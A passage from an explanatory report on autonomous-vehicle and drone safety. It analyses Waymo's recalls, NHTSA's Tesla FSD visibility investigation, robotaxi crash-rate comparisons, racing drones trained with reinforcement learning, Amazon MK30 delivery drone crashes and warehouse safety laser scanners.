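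Waymo's recalls cover every car with the affected software, whether or not that car has made an error, so the vehicle counts mainly reflect the size of its fleet. A recall can also be filed months after unaffected software is released. In 2024 NHTSA began investigating Waymo over collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, among other incidents. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May 2025, covered 1,212 cars with software older than a release made six months earlier, on 7 November 2024.

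The table summarises Waymo's five recalls from December 2025 to November 2026.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the car detected | What it did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | The stopped bus | Slowed or stopped, then drove on too early | Software update, completed in November 2025 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Water that might be too deep to cross | Slowed but drove on | Limits on where and when cars drive; permanent fix in development at filing |
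| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | The zone in some cases, perhaps not in others | Entered and drove at speed | Software update, completed in June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Unclear from Waymo's statement | Entered and kept driving | In development; freeway rides suspended |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | The officer's signal, until something blocked the view | Failed to stay stopped | Software update, completed in November 2026 |

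### School buses

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars stopped or began to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on while those signals were still active. The cars had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly, so better sensors would probably not have helped.

Waymo traces the mistake to features that keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. If the software classified a waiting car as being in the way, the car drove on. These features were already in the software, but the problem appeared only with a release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as obstructing a bus that had stopped for children.

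Retraining can change a network's behaviour where engineers intended no change, as the previous section noted. Here a change to one component triggered an old feature in another. The changed method was probably learned, because *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows predictions about other road users among the outputs of the company's trained model. Waymo doesn't identify the method in the filing, or say whether hand-written code or a network decides when to make way for a bus.

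Waymo's monitoring flagged the first known case on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated the software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In December, its safety board decided to issue a recall after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

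Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district counted five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo believed that its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating incidents in Austin, including ones on 12 and 14 January 2026.

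In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished the update. The blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is withheld from the published document.

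The update may have reduced violations even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and NHTSA had longer than that to collect later incidents. If there were ten violations in the first two months and twelve in the next six, for example, most would have come after the update, yet the monthly rate would have fallen by 60 per cent. The later incidents show that the update failed to eliminate the behaviour, or that another fault also causes it.

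In *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, St-Pierre (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. Citations don't capture every violation, because someone has to catch the car and issue the ticket. Austin's schools recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's recorded six, according to St-Pierre.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect, which is that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water in a lane.

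Slowing down is a sensible first response to water of unknown depth because it gives the car more time to measure, but it doesn't make deep water passable. Waymo warns that a car entering deep water can lose control. From 40 mph, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road needs about 40 m to stop, not counting reaction time. Waymo's filing doesn't state how far away the car was when it detected the water, so it's unclear whether the car had room to stop. Stopping on a fast road also risks a rear-end collision, and the planner may have given that risk too much weight.

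Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather limits and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads that might flood. These restrictions make a car less likely to meet deep water but don't change what it decides to do if it meets some. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing one.

### Closed freeway lanes

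Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones planned in advance. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between traffic cones into closed lanes on 18 May.

Waymo attributes the Bay Area entries to wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. A planner may give each possible path a penalty and pick the one with the lowest. If the penalty for staying beside a swerving lorry is higher than the penalty for crossing a line of cones, the car will enter the closed lane even though it has detected every cone. Correcting that error would require changing the penalties, whereas better detection would correct the Phoenix mistake.

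The June update addressed both problems. It improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures for avoiding planned closures and made more help available from remote staff. The company had suspended freeway driving after the May incidents and began resuming it on 25 June, four days before the last car received the update.

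Waymo cars were entering closed lanes again by autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one group of these incidents, on 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Rivers reports that the next day a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were deliberately holding back traffic.

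California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, which five of its 13 operating areas had offered (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second freeway halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

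Waymo filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had no remedy yet and knew of no collisions or injuries from these events. The June update may have missed some kinds of closure, or a later release may have weakened it, but Waymo's statement isn't enough to tell which.

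### When something blocks the view

The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal reports that the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

An officer's instruction to wait still applies when a passing bus hides the officer. If the software treated the instruction as over once it could no longer detect the officer, it had a memory problem, the kind of partial observability described in the first section. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

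In another case, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off on 23 January 2026. According to NHTSA, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Both NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

Even a perfect reaction may come too late when someone runs out from behind a parked car, as the blind-corner calculation showed. The investigators therefore need to know how fast the car was going before the child appeared, and whether it should have been going slower because of the school, the children and the parked cars. If so, the mistake was again one of judgement, because the car could have detected all these warning signs.

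### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, leaves the driver responsible, so its safety depends partly on warning the driver when the cameras' view is poor. Tesla added software to do this, called a degradation detection system, when it began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021. In October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether that software worked.

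By March 2026, the investigation covered nine crashes, which had caused one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reviews crashes in which FSD failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

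An alert that comes one second before impact is of little use, because a driver might need roughly two seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. At 65 mph, a car covers 58 m in that time.

The warning software may rely on the same cameras as the driving network. If so, when low sun washes out the car ahead, both have to work from the same poor image. A radar would add evidence from a sensor that glare doesn't affect.

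Tesla reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the warning software the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. The summary of CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports this as "may have prevented only three", which is a stronger claim because an earlier alert can affect a crash without preventing it.

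In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an *engineering analysis*, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to CBT News. On 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests for information, due by 12 August. At that point the investigation was still open, and there had been no recall over the alleged defect.

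NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla for the sizes of the training and test datasets behind two versions of a "Vision Failsafe", and for counts of its false alarms and missed detections. This implies that a trained classifier decides whether visibility is bad. NHTSA also asks what changes Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility. Engineers can reduce a classifier's false alarms by raising its threshold, but it then misses more real cases. Tesla's answers should show whether it made that tradeoff.

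NHTSA is also asking Tesla why it changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. It asks whether several public statements are accurate, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes that has less reason to take over in fog. NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

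NHTSA also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of a camera-only system. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with that of an average human driver over the same distance in the cities where it operates. If its cars have $C_W$ crashes in $M_W$ miles and human drivers have $C_H$ crashes in $M_H$ miles, the reduction is

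$$1-\frac{C_W/M_W}{C_H/M_H}.$$

Tsui, who heads Waymo's machine-learning platform, reports results from more than 170 million driverless miles through December 2025. They show reductions of 82 to 92 per cent in crashes that set off an airbag, crashes that injured someone, and crashes that caused a serious injury or worse.

These figures come from Waymo, which has a commercial interest in them, so a replication by outsiders would be stronger evidence. The human crash rate is also partly an estimate, because police records miss some minor injury crashes and the analyst has to judge how many to add. For example, if robotaxis have 0.72 injury crashes per million miles and police record 3 for human drivers, the reduction is 76 per cent. If the analyst raises the human figure to 4, the reduction becomes 82 per cent.

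It is also difficult to compare robotaxis with private cars on similar roads, because a robotaxi fleet may spend more or less of its time on slow, crowded streets than private cars in the same city do. The average driver is a low standard in some respects, since the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars with poor brakes. A robotaxi could do better than that average and still do worse than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

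Even with the smallest of the three reductions, the human benchmark has more than five times as many such crashes per mile as Waymo's cars. Errors in the benchmark would have to be very large to cancel that difference, so Waymo's cars probably injure people less often than average drivers on the roads where they operate. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because only about two deaths would be expected in 170 million miles at the average American rate.

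### How both records can be true

Injury rates don't include dangerous driving that hurts no one, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering an empty construction zone. A regulator can still demand action in such cases, because the next car might hit a child or a road worker.

Even if these errors did cause injuries, the overall injury crash rate could stay far below the human one. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, or about 50 million miles in half a year. The construction-zone filing lists 13 entries for the first half of 2026, or about one for every 4 million miles at that pace. If human drivers had 4 injury crashes per million miles, they would have 200 over 50 million miles, and a fleet with 82 per cent fewer would have 36. If all 13 entries had also injured someone, the fleet's total would have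 been 49, still about 75 per cent below the human figure.

An overall crash rate can improve while one group's risk rises. If road workers suffered all of the extra injuries while other people got most of the benefits, they would have reason to object to being judged by the average. Waymo's overall figures can't rule out a higher risk for people in construction zones.

Rare mistakes also become frequent in a large fleet. In a fleet that drives two million miles a week, a mistake that happens once per million miles happens about twice a week. When NHTSA opened the school-bus case, it cited the fleet's mileage as a reason to think other similar incidents had probably already happened.

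The mistakes also come in clusters, because the cars run the same software. Five cars entered Phoenix construction zones on one day, and seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on another. A closure that confuses one robotaxi will probably confuse the next, whereas human drivers don't all interpret cones the same way. The number of separate causes may therefore be much smaller than the number of incidents. Shared software also makes repairs fast, since one correct update can fix the whole fleet within days.

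The low injury rate is thus evidence about ordinary driving, where the fleet has most of its experience, while the recalls identify situations where the cars made poor decisions. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis needs both kinds of evidence, and it also needs to know how much construction work and how many school buses it has.

### What crash reports leave out

Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA under the federal Standing General Order of 2021. Passing a school bus or driving through cones isn't a crash, so regulators may learn of it only from police, schools, videos or the company. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA's first school-bus investigation followed a video from Atlanta.

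Reporting also depends on what a company knows about its cars. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica crash on the day it happened and filed the required report five days later. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 almost seven months after it happened. The delay alone doesn't prove a violation, because a company can't report a crash it hasn't heard of, but it left NHTSA without the information during that time.

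Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period it investigated. Of the nine crashes in the case, only seven have report numbers under the federal order. More than nine FSD crashes may therefore have happened in bad visibility, and nobody outside Tesla can tell how many more.

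Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven. In July 2026 NHTSA was still asking Tesla for the miles its cars had driven each month in each driving mode. Even with those figures, comparing Tesla directly with Waymo would be unfair. Waymo owns and monitors its cars, while Tesla's belong to customers who supervise the system and often prevent crashes by taking over. The company that finds more of its own crashes would also appear more dangerous.

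Published reports can omit details as well. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's report of a November 2024 crash in San Francisco. The car stopped at an intersection for a traffic officer, reversed about one car length, and was in a collision involving a pickup truck. The day and street names are blanked out, which makes it harder for outsiders to find witnesses or compare the site with those of other incidents.

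### Causes the filings don't explain

NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, which Waymo left blank in its school-bus, flooded-road and construction-zone filings. The school-bus filing is the clearest of the three, and its description of the defect includes the cause. But Waymo doesn't explain in the filing why the new prediction method misinterpreted a stopped bus, or why testing before the release didn't catch the error.

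The flooded-road filing doesn't explain why the car drove on. The software may have estimated that the water was shallow, which would call for better depth estimates, or the planner may have treated slowing down as enough for any flood, which would call for a rule that makes the car stop. For the Bay Area closures, the phrase "and/or" makes it unclear how many of the seven cars recognised the construction zone and entered it anyway.

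None of the three filings distinguishes trained networks from hand-written code. A change to priorities could mean a new rule, a different number in a cost formula, or retraining with a different reward. The recalls therefore don't show whether reinforcement learning or any other training method caused these failures. The 2023 Cruise robotaxi crash, covered in the section on safeguards, also involved a harmful manoeuvre after the car had detected a collision.

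Investigators could answer much of this from logs. They would need a record of what the car detected, what it predicted other road users would do, and which paths it considered before choosing one. The components in Waymo's design pass readable outputs to one another, so the company probably has such records. For the Tesla crashes, NHTSA has asked for video and for renderings of each car's planned path and the other road users around it.

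## What do drone races and delivery drone crashes show?

In most of the road crashes above, nobody outside the company can tell which part of the controller was learned. Drone racing is easier to study because the teams publish their designs, and a DRL policy flies several of the fastest drones. The drones fly through a series of square gates in a set order, at speeds of up to about 100 km/h. Human pilots race the same courses wearing headsets that show live video from their drones.

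### Swift

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) introduced Swift, a drone that raced human champions using only the sensors it carried. Its perception system estimates the drone's position, speed and orientation from camera images and an inertial sensor. This estimate drifts, so a trained network also detects the corners of gates in the images. The software has a map of the gates, so it can calculate the drone's position from these corners and correct the estimate with a Kalman filter. The policy, a small two-layer network, then sets the total thrust and three turning rates, the same commands a human pilot gives.

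The team first trained the policy in a simulator, rewarding it for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view. They then used it to fly a drone on the real track while motion-capture cameras measured the drone's exact position. They compared these measurements with the onboard estimates and the simulator's predictions to learn how the real drone's perception and flight differed from the simulated ones. They added these differences to the simulator and trained the policy further. In the races, Swift flew without motion capture.

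Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three champions: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta, and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. If each race were a coin flip, Swift would win at least 15 about a fifth of the time, so the results show Swift at the champions' level but not clearly above it. Swift also recorded the fastest race, by half a second. It lost four races by hitting the other drone, four by hitting a gate, and two by being slower.

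Swift collided with opponents because its policy received no information about the other drone. The policy took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind, while a human pilot with a safe lead can slow down. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots. At 22 m/s, a drone travels 0.9 m in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 m in 220. This faster reaction could not help Swift avoid obstacles that were missing from its policy's observations.

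Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that Swift can fail if the lighting changes the track's appearance, because its perception system relies on the surroundings looking as they did in training. Human pilots cope with such changes. They can also often keep flying after a crash, which Swift never learned to do.

### Abu Dhabi, 2025

In April 2025 a competition in Abu Dhabi banned motion capture. Each drone had one camera and an inertial sensor, and had to fly two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 m wide. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, from Delft University of Technology. A trained network marks the gates in each image, hand-designed software calculates the drone's position from them, and a policy trained with PPO sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second.

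The Delft drone beat three human champions in a knockout tournament and had the fastest time, 16.56 s. The published results don't include a finishing time for either side in the final, so the evidence that the Delft drone was faster comes from the other flights. Two other teams' autonomous drones also have no finishing times in their quarter-finals, which they lost to pilots who took 23 and 24 s.

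The team trained several policies and found that the faster ones were less reliable. The slowest completed 38 of 43 flights, and most of its failures came from hardware or development problems. The policy that won the time trial completed five of seven. In simulation, all the policies succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. The simulator predicted lap times well but crashes less well, because it did not reproduce the real drone's errors in estimating its position.

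Both of the time-trial policy's crashes began with the accelerometer, which can measure up to 16 g. In the sharpest turns, thrust and vibration together exceeded that limit. The Kalman filter then used false acceleration readings and gave the policy a badly wrong position. To fix this, the team added a hand-designed check that replaces the measurement with the prediction from a model of the drone when the two differ too much. With the fix, the drone completed all three flights, although by the calculation in the section on benchmarks, its true failure rate could still have been as high as 63 per cent.

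Electrical interference also corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the camera images in ten recorded flights. The drone completed the course with half its images corrupted. In the worst flight, it covered more than 25 m without a valid image and passed through one gate before hitting the next. It could fly that far without valid images because the gates were where the map put them and nothing else was in the way.

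To prepare for different lighting, Bahnam and colleagues trained the gate detector mostly on synthetic images with random changes in colour and brightness. A race in one hall can't show how much this helps. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) report that their racing drone coped with several lighting conditions. They retrained its gate detector for a new track using as few as 80 hand-corrected images. A classical planner flew the drone, so these results are not evidence about DRL. The drone lost to a human pilot, whose best lap was 5.04 s against its 5.60 s.

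The Delft drone could not detect other drones. This did not matter in the knockout races, but in a race between four autonomous drones it caught up with slower ones, flew into one of them and finished third.

### Several drones at once

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave the policy the missing information by providing each drone with the relative position and velocity of every other drone. Their simulator also included the downward wind from the drones' propellers. During training, the policy raced against its own earlier versions three quarters of the time. Otherwise it raced against opponents from a fixed set of 20 other policies, some of which ignored their opponents.

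The team compared this method with simpler ones in simulation. Policies trained alone all followed the same racing line, and in four-drone races they collided at the first gate 85 per cent of the time. Four policies trained together learned to avoid one another almost perfectly, but when each raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60 per cent of the race on average. Each had adapted to the particular policies it trained with, much as the crowd-navigation policies described earlier can learn to rely on others making room. Averaged over races with one to eight drones, the new method had a crash rate of 23 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for policies trained alone. With eight drones, twice as many as in training, average completion fell to 56 per cent.

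The team also raced real drones, some of them against Schaepper, who had raced against Swift. The table gives the average share of a three-lap race that each side completed before a crash.

| Race | Policy flights | Policy's average completion (%) | Schaepper's average completion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| Two drones, no human | 6 | 100 | – |
| Three drones, no human | 9 | 100 | – |
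| Four drones, no human | 12 | 90.9 | – |
| One drone against Schaepper | 5 | 100 | 53.3 |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 12 | 91.7 | 58.3 |

Average completion makes crashes look rarer than they are. The average in the last row is 91.7 per cent, but its 12 flights come from only four races, and in one of those races two of the autonomous drones collided in mid-air. Schaepper's drone also made contact with its opponent once in the one-against-one races. Geles and colleagues attribute most of Schaepper's crashes to the risks he took to catch up, which is plausible, since he never crashed when flying alone.

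Motion capture supplied every drone's position in these tests. A drone that relied on its own camera would lose track of any opponent outside its field of view.

### Power cut in the air

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone takes off vertically on six propellers, then flies forward like an aeroplane. It weighs about 83 lb (38 kg) and releases its package from about 13 feet above the ground. Amazon has not disclosed whether or how the drone's controller uses learning, so its crashes are not evidence for or against DRL, but they show what any controller for such a drone has to handle.

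On 16 December 2024, two MK30 drones crashed at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, a reprint of a Bloomberg article, reports that one cut power to its propellers at 217 feet (66 m) and the other did the same four minutes later at 183 feet. Their software had wrongly registered them as being on the ground. An object dropped from 66 m lands in under four seconds, which leaves little time to restart the motors and regain control.

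RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's finding that the cause was a false altitude indication resulting from a recent software update. Accounts differ on whether rain was involved. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made their lidar more prone to errors in rain. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) adds that the update had increased the lidar's sensitivity. But according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

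Both accounts could be partly right. The NTSB's report on a later accident at Pendleton used weather data from a station a nautical mile away, which could miss a light shower. The record for December lists visual flying conditions, which do not rule out drizzle. Rain is also a plausible cause, given the false lidar returns described earlier, and Amazon later warned that dust near Phoenix could, in rare cases, make altitude readings inaccurate. Whether the fault needed rain matters for testing, because dry test flights could not have revealed a fault that occurred only in rain, while ordinary test flights had a better chance of catching one that occurred in dry air.

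### How a drone decides that it has landed

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two *squat switches*, metal prongs that are pushed in when the drone touches the ground. A person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27 needed two of three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, to agree before it concluded that it had landed. If each sensor gives a false "landed" signal with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two do so at once is

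$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3\approx 3p^2.$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, that is about three in a million. The real figure would be worse if mud could jam both switches.

Amazon left the switches off the MK30, possibly because it only drops packages in customers' gardens, while the MK27's designers wanted that drone to be able to land there. Three people familiar with the crashes told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented them. Amazon called it irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident.

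Under the MK27's rule as described, two working switches would have outvoted a false lidar reading, so the critics have the stronger argument. However, nobody has tested the old switches with the new software, and the rest of the aircraft had changed too. Amazon says the MK30 now uses several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading can no longer cause an accident, which suggests that one could before the change.

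Squat switches, which detect weight on the landing gear, do not help if the software can register a landing without them. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes the 2019 crash in Manassas, Virginia, of an experimental passenger aircraft built by Aurora Flight Sciences and flying with no one on board. Its software registered a landing if either the squat switches closed or the acceleration changed abruptly, as it does on touchdown. During an automatic landing, the airframe vibrated strongly enough to cross the acceleration threshold. The software switched to ground mode and idled the motors, and the aircraft fell onto the runway.

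When any one sensor can signal a landing, each added sensor is another possible source of a false signal. The aircraft also carried a radar altimeter, which could have contradicted the signal, but the software did not use it to detect the ground in that test. Engineers had based the threshold on earlier vibration measurements, and the vibrations in the accident were stronger. Hand-written rules can therefore fail under distribution shift, as trained networks can.

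### Avoiding one obstacle and hitting another

In February 2025 Amazon tested how an MK30 delivery drone at Pendleton would handle two obstacles at once. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) says staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, a sensible response to that hazard alone, but struck the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then took off again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed.

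Amazon reported no mechanical fault before the accident. The NTSB attributed the accident to a failure to stay clear of an obstacle, which led to the loss of control. It did not explain the unplanned take-off. A race never tests whether a drone will land or wait to avoid a collision, because doing either would lose the race.

### One crane, two drones

Amazon had resumed deliveries by the time two of its MK30 drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. This timeline comes from NTSB Reports, a website that republishes National Transportation Safety Board records but is independent of the agency.

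| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The mobile crane arrives at the building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:47 | One drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:49 | It hits the crane |
| 09:56 | Another drone leaves |
| 09:58 | It hits the crane |
| About midday | Amazon's next scan is due |

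The planned altitude was about 200 feet, and the crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet. The morning scan may have been accurate, since nobody had raised the crane yet. With one scan at about seven and another at noon, an obstacle that appears at a random time between them goes unnoticed for two and a half hours on average.

Extra drones gave no protection, because every drone on that route relied on the same outdated information. One error could affect the whole fleet, as with the software that Waymo's cars share. If Amazon had kept sending a drone that way every nine minutes until noon, another 13 could have hit the crane. The crane operator lowered the boom after the second impact, and Amazon briefly paused the service.

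According to NTSB Reports, the first drone's recording stopped at 09:49:03 and the second drone left more than seven minutes later. A rule that suspended all flights on a route whenever a drone stopped sending data would also have saved the second drone, even if nobody knew about the crane.

It is less clear what the drones could detect. The second drone dropped from about 200 feet to 60 in its last four seconds of data, either before or after the impact, according to FLYING. It had been flying east, and its data ended about 160 feet east of the crane, which suggests that it hit the boom and then fell.

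Amazon said its review had found no problem with the drones or their supporting technology, according to TipRanks, which relayed a TechCrunch report. The company added more thorough inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. If the drones did work as designed, the design relied on people on the ground to spot a raised crane on the route. The MK30 can detect some things in the air, and Amazon credits it with preventing collisions with crewed aircraft, according to FLYING's *Amazon Breaks From Commercial Drone Industry on Safety*. However, a system that is good at detecting aircraft may still miss the thin lattice of a crane boom.

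The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association cited two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes of each other in its response to proposed US rules for expanding drone flights. It argued that the crashes pointed to a systemic problem.

### Cables

On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a customer's back garden. FLYING reports that it then made what Amazon calls a *safe contingent landing*, in which the drone scans the ground for a clear spot and lands there. Its propellers were damaged, but nobody was hurt. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened an investigation, but the NTSB considered the incident too minor for one.

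A year later, on 20 November 2026, another MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable after making a delivery in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. The customer, quoted in *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026), said the cable knocked off a propeller and the drone tried to keep climbing. It crashed onto a neighbour's garage and became tangled in power lines. Nobody was injured. The FAA is investigating. Gil reported on 25 November that the NTSB had not decided whether to investigate, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* lists both agencies as investigating.

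The two accidents happened in the same phase of flight and involved the same kind of obstacle, so whatever Amazon changed after Waco did not solve the problem everywhere. Cables are hard to detect. At 10 m, a cable 1 cm thick spans about 0.06 degrees, or roughly one pixel for a camera with a 90-degree view that is 1,500 pixels wide. A map can't include every cable either, because there are too many and people move them too often.

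The fallback manoeuvre worked in Waco but not in Michigan, possibly because the damage there was worse. A drone with a missing propeller may be unable to reach a clear landing spot even if it can detect one.

### What each one tests

Races have clearly shown that DRL policies can control an aircraft near its physical limits, but they test little else that matters for deliveries. The gates have a known shape and mapped positions, the hall has no rain or gusts, and no new obstacles, such as cranes, appear between laps. All 43 flights of Delft's most reliable policy total about 15 minutes in the air.

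A delivery service tests, over a very large number of flights, whether a drone can cope with obstacles and faults its designers did not plan for. Amazon told Gil that its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day and had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages so far in 2026. Gil lists one other MK30 crash that year, into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February. If those two were the only crashes in at least 200,000 deliveries, the rate was at most one in 100,000, compared with about one failure in nine flights for the Delft policy.

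The racing drone was flying as fast as it could between narrow gates, so that comparison doesn't show that the MK30 has the better controller. But it illustrates how far a racing result is from the reliability that deliveries need. Amazon wants to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030. At that volume, one crash per 100,000 deliveries would mean 5,000 crashes a year. Each could also do more damage than a racing drone's crash. The MK30 flies over houses, and if it fell from 66 m, it would hit the ground with about 60 times the energy of the Delft drone at its top speed, ignoring air resistance.

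Race organisers could narrow the gap by hanging a cable across the course between heats without telling the teams, and by scoring a safe landing higher than a crash.

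## What keeps warehouse robots from hitting people, and when does it fail?

Cutting the power is usually the safest way for a warehouse robot to respond to trouble, whereas Amazon's drones fell when their software cut power to the propellers. The industry's main protection for people relies on this. A *safety laser scanner*, a lidar certified for protecting people, monitors the floor around the vehicle. If something gets too close, a separate safety controller disconnects the motors and applies the brakes, whatever the navigation system has commanded. This works the same way whether the navigation system uses a classical planner or a learned policy. Many of these machines are *automated guided vehicles* (AGVs), which carry loads without a driver.

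### How large the protective field has to be

SICK's *Safe AGV Forklift* (2017), a manual from a German sensor maker, describes a driverless forklift with two scanners, one facing forward and one facing backward, towards the forks. Each scanner covers two zones in a flat plane near the floor. The ordinary control system slows the vehicle when anything enters the larger zone, the *warning field*, and the safety controller stops it when anything enters the smaller *protective field*. The safety controller also stops the vehicle if a scanner loses power or develops an internal fault. A neural network keeps producing commands even when its sensor is dead.

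The vehicle has to be able to stop within the length of its protective field. SICK's *Operating instructions microScan3 Safety laser scanner* (2016) gives that length as

$$S_L=S_A+65\ \text{mm}+Z_R+Z_F+Z_B.$$

$S_A$ is the stopping distance, including the distance the vehicle covers while the scanner and controller respond. The 65 mm allows for measurement error. $Z_R$ adds 350 mm if a retroreflector is near the field, because strong reflections distort the measurement. $Z_F$ adds up to 150 mm for vehicles that sit close to the floor, because the scanner detects a person's leg and the toes stick out in front of the leg. $Z_B$ allows for worn brakes.

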